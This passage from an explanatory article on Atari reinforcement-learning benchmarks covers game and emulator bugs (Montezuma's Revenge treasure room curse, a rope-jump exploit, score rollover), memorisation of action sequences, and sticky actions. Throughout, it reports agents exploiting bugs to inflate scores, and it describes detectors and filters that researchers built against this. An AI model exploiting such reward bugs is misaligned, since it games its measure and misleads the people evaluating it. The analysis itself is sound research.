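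A policy from a typical training run averaged 27,052 points over 100 test plays and finished the first level in 60% of them. Some other plays scored over 100,000, with a high of 804,900. The researchers attributed these scores to an unreported bug and excluded the affected plays from the average.

They did, however, list 804,900 as their method's maximum in a comparison with earlier work, where the next-highest maximum was Salimans and Chen's 74,500. The mean and maximum in that row therefore come from different sets of plays, and a reader who saw only the table could mistake the maximum for the score of an exceptionally good game. Ecoffet and colleagues later excluded papers that reported only a maximum from their own comparison, because a single lucky play can raise the maximum so much.

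### The treasure room curse

Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge* page describes a trick, credited to Enrique Rodriguez, for staying in the treasure room. If the player keeps pushing against the right-hand side, where Joe came in, until the music stops, Joe doesn't fall through the floor. The player can then collect jewels for as long as they like, even enough to roll the score over at one million, but can never leave the room.

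Go-Explore found this "treasure room curse" without being told about it. In the version that used only shrunken screens, 57 of 100 runs finished the first level, and in 51 of those 57 the highest-scoring path exploited the curse. The archive's rules probably contributed to this. Each extra jewel gives a higher-scoring path to a screen that looks much the same, so the new path replaces the stored one. This also resets the count of how often the search has chosen that cell, which makes the search more likely to choose it again.

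Runs that used knowledge of the game spent less time on the curse. Their cells recorded Joe's position, room, level and keys, and the search was more likely to choose cells in the highest level reached so far. In the 2021 version, a cell's weight is divided by ten for each level it is below the highest. Once one path had escaped to level 2, the search was therefore less likely to return to the treasure room on level 1. None of the highest-scoring paths in these runs used the curse.

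Before training any networks on paths from the runs without such knowledge, Ecoffet and colleagues dropped every path that ended on a lower level than the highest in the archive. A cursed player cannot leave the treasure room, so a path that reached a new level cannot have triggered the curse on the previous one. The filter could still let through a path that was cursed on the highest level, but this was probably rare because only one of the 100 runs finished level 2. The filter also relies on the level number, which Ecoffet and colleagues count as knowledge of the game elsewhere in the paper.

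The trained networks averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts. The curse in the first level's treasure room cannot explain their score, because they finished that level in 99.8% of test plays and so almost never got stuck in the room. The search phase's average of 57,439 is harder to interpret, because the filter seems to have applied only to the paths chosen for training.

In 2021, the team counted scores only at the end of an episode and trained only on paths that reached the end. A cursed path would probably have had to run until the time limit to qualify. The search phase now averaged 24,758, less than half the earlier figure, while the trained networks scored 43,791, almost the same as before. These results would make sense if the curse had inflated the earlier search average, but the team had also changed other settings.

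### Did the 2018 agent find the same bug?

The bug behind the score of 804,900 was probably the treasure room curse. The policies finished the first level in most plays, so they regularly entered the treasure room, and fewer than 800 extra jewels would raise an average game to that score. Garmulewicz and colleagues called the bug unreported, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because they could easily have missed a trick that appears only on fan sites.

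The identification is uncertain because their paper links to a video of the bug but does not explain how it works. The score could also have come from the bug in the middle room that Mhammedi and Cohan described eight years later, although that would have been much slower because the agent has to wait for the key on every round. A fault in the ALE that keeps an agent on its last life from advancing to the next level could also explain the score, if jewels keep appearing in the meantime. Anyone with the video could check whether the points come from jewels in the treasure room.

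### The jump from the rope

Mhammedi and Cohan, of Google Research, also search the game by saving and loading emulator states, but without an archive of cells. They run 128 copies of the game in four groups of 32. Each copy repeats one random action for 5 to 15 steps, occasionally taking a different one. The search then replaces every copy that has lost a life with a duplicate of the surviving copy in its group that has the most points. If several are tied, it duplicates the one in the least familiar situation.

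During this search they found a previously undocumented bug in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a skull. If Joe is carrying a key when he jumps left from a rope on the right and hits the platform where the skull rolls, the game takes the key and awards points. The effect resembles opening a door, so the program may be treating the platform as one, but this is a guess.

Because the key in the first room reappears, Joe can keep going back for it and repeating the same jump forever. Unlike in the treasure room, he could leave at any time, but the search would keep him there because it compares points first and uses unfamiliarity only to break ties. A copy that has just earned points from the bug therefore beats every copy that is exploring somewhere new. Groups with fewer points than the overall winner also restart from the winner's position, which would spread the loop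 to all four groups.

To prevent this, Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that checks the screen whenever a copy earns points. It raises an alarm if both of these conditions hold:

minₖ ‖c − cₖ‖ < τ₁

max |fᵢ − fᵢ₋₁| > τ₂

The first condition checks whether Joe is in the middle room. It compares c, a 20 × 20 pixel patch of the current screen, with the cₖ, which are patches saved from the middle room on different levels. The condition is met if the distance ‖c − cₖ‖ is below the threshold τ₁ for any saved patch. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the patches' pixels.

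The second condition checks for the jump. The detector takes the last four frames, fᵢ, within a box around the rope and finds the largest change in any pixel from one frame to the next. A change above the threshold τ₂ means something moved suddenly, as Joe does when he leaves the rope.

When the alarm detects the bug, the search treats that copy of the game as dead, as if Joe had lost a life. The copy cannot be chosen as the winner, and at the next round the search replaces it with a duplicate of a copy that did not use the bug. Cancelling only the points would have kept a copy in which Joe had lost his key and gained nothing.

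It makes sense to set the detector's thresholds to favor false alarms over missed jumps. A false alarm costs the search only one of 128 copies for a single round. A missed jump is much worse because the search would probably pick that copy as the winner and duplicate it.

The search averaged 98,249 points, and the agents trained on its paths averaged 196,312, more than four times the score of Go-Explore's networks without game knowledge. But the detector was active only during the search. In the second phase the agents trained on the game's own rewards, so they could have learned the jump by themselves, although the paths they practised on should not have contained it. The reappearing key could also explain the highest scores. Counting the points the agents earn in the middle room during test plays would show whether the bug contributed.

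### Filter, patch or leave the points in?

Mhammedi and Cohan also excluded the treasure room curse from their test scores by discarding any play in which an agent received 30 or more rewards of exactly 1,000 points in a row. Garmulewicz and colleagues likewise dropped affected plays from their mean. Discarding these plays keeps huge scores out of the average, but it can make an agent look worse than it is, because an agent has to finish nearly the whole level before it can trigger the curse.

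A hypothetical set of 100 plays illustrates the size of the effect. Forty end on the first level with 15,000 points each. The other 60 reach the treasure room. Of those, 20 move on normally and finish with 35,000 points each, while 40 trigger the curse and finish with 800,000 each. In this example, all 60 would have finished with 35,000 in the patched game.

| How the researchers treat the curse | Average score |
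|---|---|
| Leave all points in | 333,000 |
| Discard the 40 cursed plays | 21,667 |
| Patch the game so that the curse cannot happen | 27,000 |

Discarding plays gives a figure about 20% lower than the patched game does, because it removes two thirds of the successful plays and none of the failures. Researchers who discard plays should therefore report how many they discarded.

Patching avoids this bias and is clearly right when the fault lies in the research software. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues corrected the ALE's handling of scores above one million, which made the emulated game more faithful to the original. The curse and the middle-room jump are probably faults in the cartridge's program, so removing them would mean testing agents on a different game. Go-Explore's filter is a compromise because it leaves the game unchanged and only restricts what the agent learns from. The agent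 could still find the bug again during training, which is why the 99.8% completion rate matters.

Leaving the points in follows the benchmark most literally, since it ranks agents by score, and requires no judgement about what counts as a bug. But it can reverse the order of the agents. Go-Explore's networks that learned from paths found with game knowledge averaged 666,474 points and finished about 50 levels per play. The 2018 agent's best play scored 804,900 points, most of them earned in a single room. If that agent did find the curse, leaving the points in would rank its best play above Go-Explore's average.

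## Which faults lie in the emulator or the score reader and not in the game?

Researchers can correct a fault in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) without changing the game their agents play, but they first have to show that it exists. Some of these faults penalise good play instead of rewarding bad play. The clearest case is score rollover, in which an agent's score passes the counter's maximum and returns to zero, and the ALE records the drop as a loss of a million points.

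### How to trace a fault

The first step is to reproduce the fault. Machado and colleagues explain that in the ALE, the same state and input always lead to the same next state, so replaying a saved list of button presses should reproduce a bug. With sticky actions, the list must contain the presses that reached the game, which can differ from the ones the agent chose. The ALE version also matters. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) describe a fix in version 0.7.0, from September 2021, as removing one of the last barriers to full determinism.

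The next step is to enter the same button presses on another emulator or an original console. If the bug appears on the console, it is in the cartridge, as with the blinking pyramid in Q*bert. If it doesn't appear, the bug may be in the emulator, but a button press that came one frame late could also explain the difference.

When no console is available for comparison, the picture on the screen can help locate the fault. The score reader only reads the console's memory, so it can return a wrong reward, a wrong number of lives or a false game over, but it cannot make an object in the game disappear. If the picture is right and the numbers are wrong, the score reader is probably at fault. A wrong picture means the fault is in the game program or the emulator. Reading the cartridge's code can show which, though for the Q*bert bug this has so far produced only a theory.

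Researchers can consult manuals and experienced players to learn how the game should behave. For example, the human record in Montezuma's Revenge is 1.2 million points, so the game does not take points away at a million. A trick that players already knew, such as the treasure room curse that Atarimania describes, is unlikely to come from the ALE. But many players also use emulators, so such reports are stronger evidence if they come from someone who played on a console.

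The table applies these tests to the known cases.

| Case | Where the cause lies | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert: endless blinking pyramid | Cartridge | Established | A player reproduced it on a console |
| Q*bert: free jump with Coily | Cartridge | Likely | Players already knew a version of the trick |
| Montezuma's Revenge: treasure room curse | Cartridge | Likely | Players describe the same trick |
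| Montezuma's Revenge: points for the jump from the rope | Cartridge | Likely | The game takes Joe's key, which a score reader cannot do |
| Montezuma's Revenge: key that reappears | Cartridge, probably by design | Likely | Some levels require the key several times |
| Several games: loss of a million points | Score reader | Established | The loss matches the counter's limit, and a patch removed it in one game |
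| Montezuma's Revenge: no next level on the last life | ALE, exact part unknown | Likely | Researchers report that the original game lacks the fault |
| BattleZone and Yars' Revenge: episodes that never end | Unknown | Unknown | Random button presses do not end them |
| Breakout and seven other games: frozen until a button press | Game as designed | Established | The right button starts the game |

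### Why did a nearly perfect Asterix agent seem to collapse?

Many Atari games store the score as decimal digits, two to a byte. Three bytes hold six digits, so the counter goes from 999,999 back to zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. A human player can simply remember having passed a million. The ALE's score reader subtracts the old score from the new one. If an agent with 999,900 points earns another 300, the counter shows 200 and the reader reports a reward of

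200 − 999,900 = −999,700

instead of +300. Each rollover therefore removes exactly 1,000,000 points from the return.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, encountered score rollover while training Rainbow, an agent that adds six improvements to the deep Q-network. In Asterix, the agent learned to play almost perfectly and ran through the counter's whole range many times before it died. The reported score kept only the last six digits, so during training it rose to a million and then collapsed to apparently random values between zero and a million. The researchers saw the same pattern in Asterix scores from two earlier papers, and also found rollover in Video Pinball and Defender.

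Rollover can put a weaker agent ahead of a stronger one. Suppose one agent always scores 900,000 points, while another scores 1,200,000, 2,350,000 and 3,100,000 in three games. The ALE would report an average of 900,000 for the first agent and 216,667 for the second, whose true average is 2,216,667.

Reward clipping affects what the agent learns from the false reward. Rainbow was trained on clipped rewards, so it received −1 instead of +1, and its next two rewards made up the difference. This probably explains why it kept playing well while its reported scores fell sharply.

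An agent that learns from raw points has good reason to avoid the rollover. Suppose it scores ten points per decision and uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Its future points are then worth 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 now, while a rollover 500 decisions away is worth −1,000,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about −6,570. The agent does best to score until just before a million and then stop, even if that means standing still or dying.

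The search phase of Go-Explore seems to have stopped short of a million points to avoid score rollover. Ecoffet and colleagues report five-run average scores of 999,975 in Q*bert, 999,900 in Road Runner and 999,999 in Video Pinball. Q*bert scores are multiples of 25, so 999,975 is the highest score the counter can show, and all five runs must have ended on it. Rollover would explain this, because a path that went past a million would have registered a far lower score than one that stopped short.

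Ecoffet and colleagues patched the ALE so that agents could learn to score more than a million in Montezuma's Revenge. Without the patch, the ALE would have registered a false loss of a million points when the score passed a million. That loss would have counted in full during training, because they rescaled the rewards instead of clipping them. With knowledge of the game built into the search, the trained networks averaged 1,731,645 points, well above the human record. The unpatched ALE would have counted a game with that score as 731,645.

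A score reader can correct the error by adding 1,000,000 whenever the score falls by an implausible amount, which turns −999,700 back into +300. Toromanoff and colleagues suggest ignoring such rewards instead, which loses only the few points earned at that moment. They report that, apart from these errors, none of the 61 games they tested gives a reward below −1,000. A limit of −1,000 looks too strict for Skiing, where the penalties for missed gates arrive at the end of the run. If they arrive in a single step, three missed gates would produce a reward of about −1,500. A limit of −500,000 would detect every rollover at a million without affecting Skiing.

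### The last life in Montezuma's Revenge

Ecoffet and colleagues found another fault in the same game. In the ALE, an agent on its last life cannot advance from the treasure room to the next level. They write that this does not happen in the original game, but do not describe a test on a console.

Policy-based Go-Explore exposed the fault. This version of the algorithm returns to earlier situations by playing the game instead of loading a saved state. The agent follows a stored path and receives a reward of 1 each time it reaches the next point on it. The game has no penalty for losing a life, so the agent learned to die on purpose to get past a hazard or return to a room's entrance more quickly.

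Discounting makes such shortcuts attractive. Suppose, for example, that the next point on the path is 50 steps away if Joe walks but only 20 steps away if he dies and reappears at the entrance. At γ = 0.99, which the researchers used, the reward is worth 0.61 if he walks and 0.82 if he dies. As in Road Runner, discounting also makes spare lives look almost worthless, so the agent has little reason to save one for the treasure room.

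The agent often reached the treasure room with no lives left and could go no further. In the original game, giving up spare lives to save time would have been sensible.

For this version of Go-Explore only, Ecoffet and colleagues worked around the fault by ending the episode at the first death, so Joe always had lives to spare when he reached the treasure room. They argue, correctly, that this doesn't make the game easier, since the agent gives up all its extra lives. The agent averaged 97,728 points under this rule. But the workaround also prevented it from dying to save time, a strategy that a patch to the ALE would have left available.

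The researchers do not name the cause. The score reader may register Joe's fall through the treasure room floor as his final death and end the episode too early. Checking the game-over signal at that moment would test this. If the ALE sends no signal and the game continues without changing level, the fault is more likely to be in the emulation.

### Episodes that never end

Toromanoff and colleagues found that some episodes never ended once they removed the usual time limit. This happened consistently in BattleZone and less often in Yars' Revenge. Taking random actions for more than 20 hours neither earned a reward nor ended the game. At 15 decisions per second, 20 hours is more than a million decisions, or about 60,000 for each of the 18 actions, so the agent had not simply failed to try the right action.

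A single episode in which the game freezes can ruin a training run. If a deep Q-network's memory holds a million decisions, a frozen game fills it in about 18.5 hours of play, and the agent then has nothing else to learn from. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore end any episode that goes five minutes without a reward. Those five minutes add 4,500 decisions, less than half a percent of such a memory.

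They blame a bug in the emulator but do not compare it with a console. The cartridge's program could freeze on original hardware too. The score reader could also be at fault. If it missed the end of the game, the agent would stay on the game-over screen, where joystick movements may have no effect, and the ALE would never end the episode. A screenshot of a frozen episode would show whether the game was already over, and people who play BattleZone for hours on a console could say whether it ever freezes there.

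### Games that wait for a button

Some games freeze by design. The Farama Foundation lists eight in which nothing moves until the player presses a button or moves the joystick. This happens only at the start in Donkey Kong and Tron Deadly Discs, but also after each lost life in Bank Heist, Bowling, Breakout, Human Cannonball, Space War and Tennis.

Some games, such as Breakout, stay frozen until the player presses the fire button. A person soon tries it, but an agent can wait indefinitely. The frozen screen does not change, so a network that always takes its top-rated action keeps choosing the same one. Sticky actions do not help, because they only repeat the previous action. An agent that sometimes acts at random will eventually press fire. Nine of the 18 actions include the fire button, so an agent that acts at random 1% of the time needs about 200 decisions on average, or 13 seconds, to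 start a game of Breakout.

Toromanoff and colleagues point out that these waits fill the agent's memory with useless experience, especially when training episodes continue after a lost life. They also suspect that the full set of 18 actions makes the right button harder to learn. In Breakout, however, the full set makes the button easier to find by chance. The game's reduced set has four actions, only one of which fires, so the same agent would need about 400 decisions with that set. They don't consider the wait a bug, and think a general agent should learn to press the button.

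Many researchers let the software press the fire button instead. The *Atari* page for EnvPool, a tool for running many games in parallel, lists an option for this called "fire-reset". The name suggests that the option acts only when an episode starts. If so, it covers every life only if researchers also end training episodes at each death. Those who follow Machado and colleagues and continue each episode until game over would need to add a button press after each lost life.

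### Which faults have the maintainers fixed?

The release notes record three corrections to the signals that tell an agent how a game is going:

- Version 0.6.0 (1 December 2017) fixed problems with how episodes end in Q*bert.
- Version 0.6.1 (21 November 2019) fixed the detection of lives in Gravitar. The program ran on from the instructions for one case into those for the next, a common slip in C++.
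- Version 0.7.4 (17 February 2022) fixed the end-of-episode signal in Chopper Command.

None of these fixes changed the cartridges, but scores in the three games from before a fix may not be comparable with scores from after it. Fixes also reach users at different times. EnvPool builds on version 0.7.5, from April 2022, which is late enough to include all three fixes but would not automatically include later ones.

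The ale-py release notes up to version 0.12.0, from 29 May 2026, have no entry for score rollover, the last-life fault or the endless episodes in BattleZone and Yars' Revenge. These faults may still have been fixed, because some entries read only "additional bug fixes" or "some game fixes". *ale-py 0.12.1* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2026) was released on 16 August.

Researchers can test their own version of the ALE for rollover without training an agent. Since version 0.7.0, the ALE has had a setRAM function that writes to the console's memory. A researcher can use it to set the score to just under a million, then earn a few points and see whether the reward is positive.

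## Can an agent score highly by memorising a sequence of button presses?

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is deterministic, so researchers can replay a bug from a saved list of button presses. An agent can score points the same way, by following a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen. This is called an open-loop policy. Machado and colleagues recall that in early versions of the ALE, a simple search for good sequences beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

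### Why the same presses gave the same game

The Atari 2600 has no hardware source of random numbers. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains how programmers made games unpredictable anyway. A typical game started with a fixed number stored on the cartridge and computed a new pseudo-random number from the previous one every frame, even during the title screen. Because people took a slightly different time to start playing each time, the action began at an unpredictable point in the series. Other games used the player's moves as a source of randomness.

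A computer program can start at exactly the same frame every time, so it meets the same enemies in the same places. The ALE's determinism comes partly from its own code. According to *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), a reset can leave the console's timers, registers and memory in different states, and Stella, the emulator inside the ALE, fills the memory at random using a seed from the computer's clock. The ALE's developers added code that cancels these differences so that every game begins in the same state.

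*Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) found lingering problems with determinism in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) that noticeably affected the paper's results for two games. It appeared shortly before the determinism fix in ALE version 0.7.0.

### How the Brute searches

Some of the ALE's developers wrote an algorithm, the Brute, specifically to exploit determinism. They mentioned it briefly in 2015, and Machado and colleagues later described it in full. The Brute builds a tree in which each node is a history, meaning the complete list of actions and screens since the start of the episode. In a deterministic game the actions determine the screens, so a node amounts to a sequence of button presses. The search repeats these steps:

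1. Start at the root of the tree, which is the beginning of the game.
2. At each node, take the action with the highest recorded value, or occasionally a random one. Break ties at random.
3. On leaving the known part of the tree, keep playing and add the new nodes until the episode ends.
4. Go back along the path from the last node to the first and update the value of every action on it.

The update rule is

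q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b)

Here h is the history, a the action, r the reward, h′ the resulting history, and b any action available next. Actions the Brute has never tried have a value of minus infinity. Rewards are not discounted, so q(h, a) is the largest number of points the Brute has found after taking action a. A single try is enough to measure an action's immediate effect, because the same action at the same node always has the same result.

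Suppose the first play earns 100 points before decision 50 and 200 after it. In a later play, a random action at decision 50 leads to 450 points instead of 200. The update raises the value of every action on the path to that point, and the Brute then follows the new path, worth 550 points, until it finds a better one.

The Brute takes random actions less often at nodes it has visited many times. Machado and colleagues give two different formulas for the probability of a random action, which give about 0.7% and 0.07% for a node with 1,000 visits. With either formula, the search spends most of its time extending one promising path instead of trying every variation near the start. They justify this by observing that in most Atari games single actions matter little compared with pursuing a goal.

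The Brute uses the screen only as a label for a node. It does not identify objects such as balls or enemies, and it treats two screens that differ in one pixel as unrelated.

### The Brute against two learning algorithms

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with a deep Q-network and Sarsa(λ), both of which learn to predict returns. Their version of Sarsa(λ) calculates each prediction as a weighted sum of hand-designed features called Blob-PROST, which record the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen and how these positions change over time.

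Each agent trained for 50 million frames, with episodes of at most five minutes. The researchers ran 24 trials of the Brute and of Sarsa but only five of the deep Q-network, which needs more expensive hardware. They then ran the experiment again with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | Deep Q-network | Deep Q-network, sticky |
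|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored highest in Asterix and Space Invaders. It failed in Freeway, where the chicken scores only by getting all the way across a busy road. Random actions rarely achieve this, so the Brute found almost no action sequences worth storing.

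These averages probably understate what the Brute had memorised, because they include plays in which a random action took it off its best path and left it with only untried actions to choose from. The 2015 comparison, in which it won 45 of 55 games, used a different evaluation protocol, which may explain part of the difference.

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. It stores what it has learned at nodes, and one repeated action can produce a screen it has not recorded at that point, which puts it at a new node. No action has been tried there, so all are tied and it picks one at random, and it does the same at the next node. After an early disturbance, it plays most of the episode at random. The version in the experiment could record several outcomes for one action, but there are far too many possible histories for it to visit them all.

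Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. This is right about the deep Q-network but slightly understates the effect on Sarsa, whose scores fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. Given the 24 trials and the reported spread, neither drop is likely to be due to chance. Sarsa may have relied partly on determinism, or the games may be harder to play when actions arrive late. In a broader comparison with earlier published results, the researchers saw lower scores for the two learning algorithms only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Breakout and Pong require hitting a ball at the right moment, which favours the second explanation.

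### What sticky actions do, frame by frame

If aₜ is the action the agent has chosen at frame t, and Aₜ is the action the game actually receives, then

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

The stickiness ς is 0.25 by default. The ALE makes a new random draw for each frame, not for each decision. If each decision lasts four frames, a new action takes effect on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 19%, two frames late in 5%, three frames late in 1% and never in the remaining 0.4%. Drawing once per decision would be much harsher, because the old action would last for all four frames in 25% of cases.

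The probability that a new action is delayed by k frames is ςᵏ(1 − ς). Machado and colleagues print this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped. Once the new action takes effect, it becomes the previous action, so repeating it changes nothing while the agent keeps choosing it. For the same reason, sticky actions have no effect on an agent that holds down one button throughout.

The Farama Foundation says 25% was the highest setting at which human testers noticed no delay. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* compares the effect to human timing, since people can't reliably press a button on an exact frame either.

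### How quickly does a memorised sequence fail?

Suppose a sequence contains ten inputs, each of which must reach the game on one exact frame. The chance that all ten do so is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

or about 6%. With 50 such inputs, it falls to about one in 1.8 million.

Most inputs allow some leeway. An input that still works up to d frames late succeeds with probability 1 − 0.25^(d+1). The table shows how much difference this makes.

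| Longest harmless delay | 10 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| One frame | 52% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Two frames | 85% | 46% | 21% |
| Three frames | 96% | 82% | 68% |

A memorised sequence fails quickly if it depends on exact frames, but a short one that tolerates small timing errors can still work. The number of inputs that need precise timing matters more than the sequence's total length. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* points out that games ignore some or all input at certain times, and that different sequences can lead to the same state. But in a game that takes its randomness from the player's moves, a single late input can change everything that follows.

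### Other ways to add randomness

Hausknecht and Stone tested three methods on two neural-network agents evolved in earlier work. One agent had evolved in the deterministic ALE and had memorised sequences, so memorisation is not limited to purpose-built searches like the Brute. The other had evolved with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each step, and it scored lower but tolerated disturbances better. A good method should lower the memorising agent's scores without affecting the other agent's.

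Starting each game with a random number of idle actions, up to 499, reduced both agents' performance. ε-greedy selection replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one with probability ε. This drastically reduced the memorising agent's performance even at ε = 0.5%, a tenth of the rate researchers commonly used. Repeating the previous action instead of taking a random one was just as effective against memorisation and had very little effect on the other agent. Sticky actions work in essentially the same way.

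The evidence is thin, because it comes from two agents and a single evaluation of 61 games for each setting. The more robust agent had also trained with random actions, which gave it an advantage under any kind of noise. But the later results for Sarsa and the deep Q-network, which were unrelated to the evolved networks, support the same conclusion.

Machado and colleagues discuss the main alternatives and find a weakness in each.

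| Method | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | The agent does nothing for a random number of steps, often up to 30 | The rest of the game is deterministic, and the effect varies between games |
| Human starts | The game begins at a random position from a person's play | The rest of the game is deterministic, and scores depend on the positions chosen |
| Random frame skips | Each action lasts a random number of frames | The agent cannot react during an action, and each new action still takes effect at once |
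| ε-greedy evaluation | A random action sometimes replaces the chosen one | One random move can ruin careful play |

No-op starts of 0 to 30 steps allow only 31 possible beginnings, so a memorising agent would need at most 31 sequences, and the Brute could learn them one by one. Machado and colleagues add that no-op starts make no difference in Freeway. But Hausknecht and Stone found that no-op starts changed their memorising agent's scores in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. They allowed up to 499 no-ops instead of 30, which may explain the disagreement.

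Human starts put the agent in a wider range of situations but make scores hard to compare. For example, a perfect Pong player wins by 21 points when it starts at the beginning of a game, but cannot reach that score when it starts late in the game.

Random frame skips come closest to sticky actions, but they make discounting irregular. An action that lasts four frames advances the game further than one that lasts two, although both are discounted as one step.

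The kind of randomness matters. In Q*bert, for example, a random action near the edge can make the character jump off the pyramid and lose a life. With sticky actions, the agent can protect itself by choosing to do nothing before it lands on an edge cube, because the old jump command will almost certainly have expired by the time it could do harm. If the game instead delayed every action by a fixed time chosen at random, the old command would continue until the delay was over, whatever the agent chose.

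### Was it fair to train Go-Explore without randomness?

Go-Explore started a dispute about when randomness has to be present. It searches Montezuma's Revenge by loading saved emulator states, then trains a network on the paths it finds. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) announced average scores of 35,410 without knowledge of the game and 469,209 with it. Both were more than three times the best earlier average for an agent without human demonstrations. The only randomness in the tests was a no-op start of up to 30 steps.

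Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions for training as well as testing, which is the basis for objecting to the comparison. They had also warned that methods like the Brute still score well after no-op starts, so the first tests could not rule out memorisation.

Comparing Go-Explore with an agent that trains with sticky actions throughout may also be unfair. Loading saved states let Go-Explore solve the first level 45 times faster than replaying its stored paths would have. The other agent cannot load a state, and replaying a stored path of 50 exact inputs would almost never bring it back to the same place. It has to learn to return there reliably before it can explore further, which is a large part of what makes the game hard.

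Lehman and colleagues had already answered some of this. They argued that the final network should be judged by whether it copes with randomness, not by how researchers found the solution. Nearly all simulators can be made deterministic and can save and restore their state, and roboticists often train in simulation before moving a policy to a real machine. Refusing to use these features would slow the search without making the result more robust. They suggested solving the problem first and adding randomness afterwards.

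Later tests largely ruled out memorisation. When Ecoffet and colleagues tested the networks with sticky actions in their 2019 paper, the version without game knowledge scored even higher than in the first tests. A memorised sequence could not have scored that highly in a game with so many jumps. The policy-based version from 2021, which does not load saved states, also handled randomness during the search. Determinism therefore speeds up the method but is not essential to it.

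The objection about comparisons still stands. A score from an agent that could save and restore the game shows what is achievable with a simulator, while a score from an agent without that ability measures how well it can explore a world it cannot rewind. Tables that rank the two together mix different measurements. The scores from Go-Explore's search phase also come from fixed lists of button presses, so they belong with the Brute's results rather than with those of trained networks.

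The Farama Foundation makes a similar distinction in its documentation, where it describes sticky actions as a way to separate research on finding the best trajectory from research on robust control. It notes that reinforcement learning researchers often want robust control.

### Do sticky actions stop bugs that need exact timing?

Machado and colleagues say that random starts are not enough, since the agent keeps exact control of its timing for the rest of the game. They cite Q*bert, where an agent can exploit bugs with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, which they learned from another researcher, Ziyu Wang. They published this the year before the Freiburg group described the endless blinking pyramid. They don't say what the bugs do, so the Freiburg group's bug may or may not be one of them.

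Sticky actions take away that exact control, but a bug that works only occasionally can still raise an agent's average score. In Q*bert, the blinking-pyramid bug was worth roughly 975,000 points per success, against a steady 16,673 for the best run without it. Even if every failed attempt scored nothing, the bug would give the higher average as long as it worked in more than 1.7% of plays. A sequence with 14 inputs on exact frames would meet that condition, because each input has a 75% chance of taking effect on time and 0.75¹⁴ is about 1.8%.

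The real bug probably requires less precise timing than that. A person triggered it by hand on a console, which would be very difficult if it needed inputs on many exact frames. An agent that watches the screen can also wait for the right moment and, if a failed attempt does no harm, try again. Sticky actions may still prevent an agent from discovering such a bug, since it learns little from an accident that it cannot easily repeat.

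Other exploits hardly depend on timing. The treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge only requires holding the joystick in one direction, which sticky actions do not affect. Luring Coily off the pyramid takes one well-timed jump, which happens on the intended frame three quarters of the time and is usually only one frame late otherwise. Punching monkeys in Kangaroo requires no more precision than ordinary play. Sticky actions defend well against memorisation, but researchers can't rely on them to remove score exploits.

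### A robot at the joystick

Real machines have irregular timing without any added randomness. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that moves an Atari joystick while a camera films the screen. The game runs in the ALE on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, rather than on an original console. The screen also displays coded markers that indicate whether the agent's reward is −1, 0 or +1.

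The game keeps running while the agent chooses an action. About 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time that a neural network needs to choose an action. This is about ten frames, whereas sticky actions delay a new input by a third of a frame on average. Variation in the delay would defeat a memorised sequence, but a constant delay would not by itself, because the agent could send every input earlier by the same amount.

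The agent learned all six games the researchers tried (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo), with at least four runs of five and a half hours for each. They then moved trained policies to a second robot and joystick of the same design. The policies did worse in every game, with the largest drops where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. In a test with two of the games, performance improved when the agent continued learning on the second robot.

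The policies that Javed and colleagues tested responded to camera images and did not replay memorised sequences. Their result shows that an agent can react to the screen and still depend on the exact timing of the machine it trained on. A test with sticky actions would catch some of this dependence, but it would not reproduce the slight differences in delay between robots.

Results from physical set-ups depend on the hardware, so other laboratories cannot reproduce them exactly. Machado and colleagues raise this problem for benchmarking in any environment that runs in real time.

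The robot could also help to trace bugs. It operates an unmodified joystick, so researchers could in principle connect that joystick to an original console and check whether an exploit found in the ALE still works there. The coded markers that supply the reward come from the program that runs the ALE, so researchers would need another way to supply it, such as reading the score from the camera image.

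## How far do time limits and weak human baselines inflate claims of superhuman play?

When researchers call an Atari agent superhuman, they usually mean that it outscored one person who had practised each game for about two hours. They measure this with the human-normalised score, which puts all games on the same scale:

normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Each term is an average number of points. Random play gets 0% and the chosen human gets 100%. The result depends heavily on who that human is and on how long the human and the agent play.

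### One agent, two baselines

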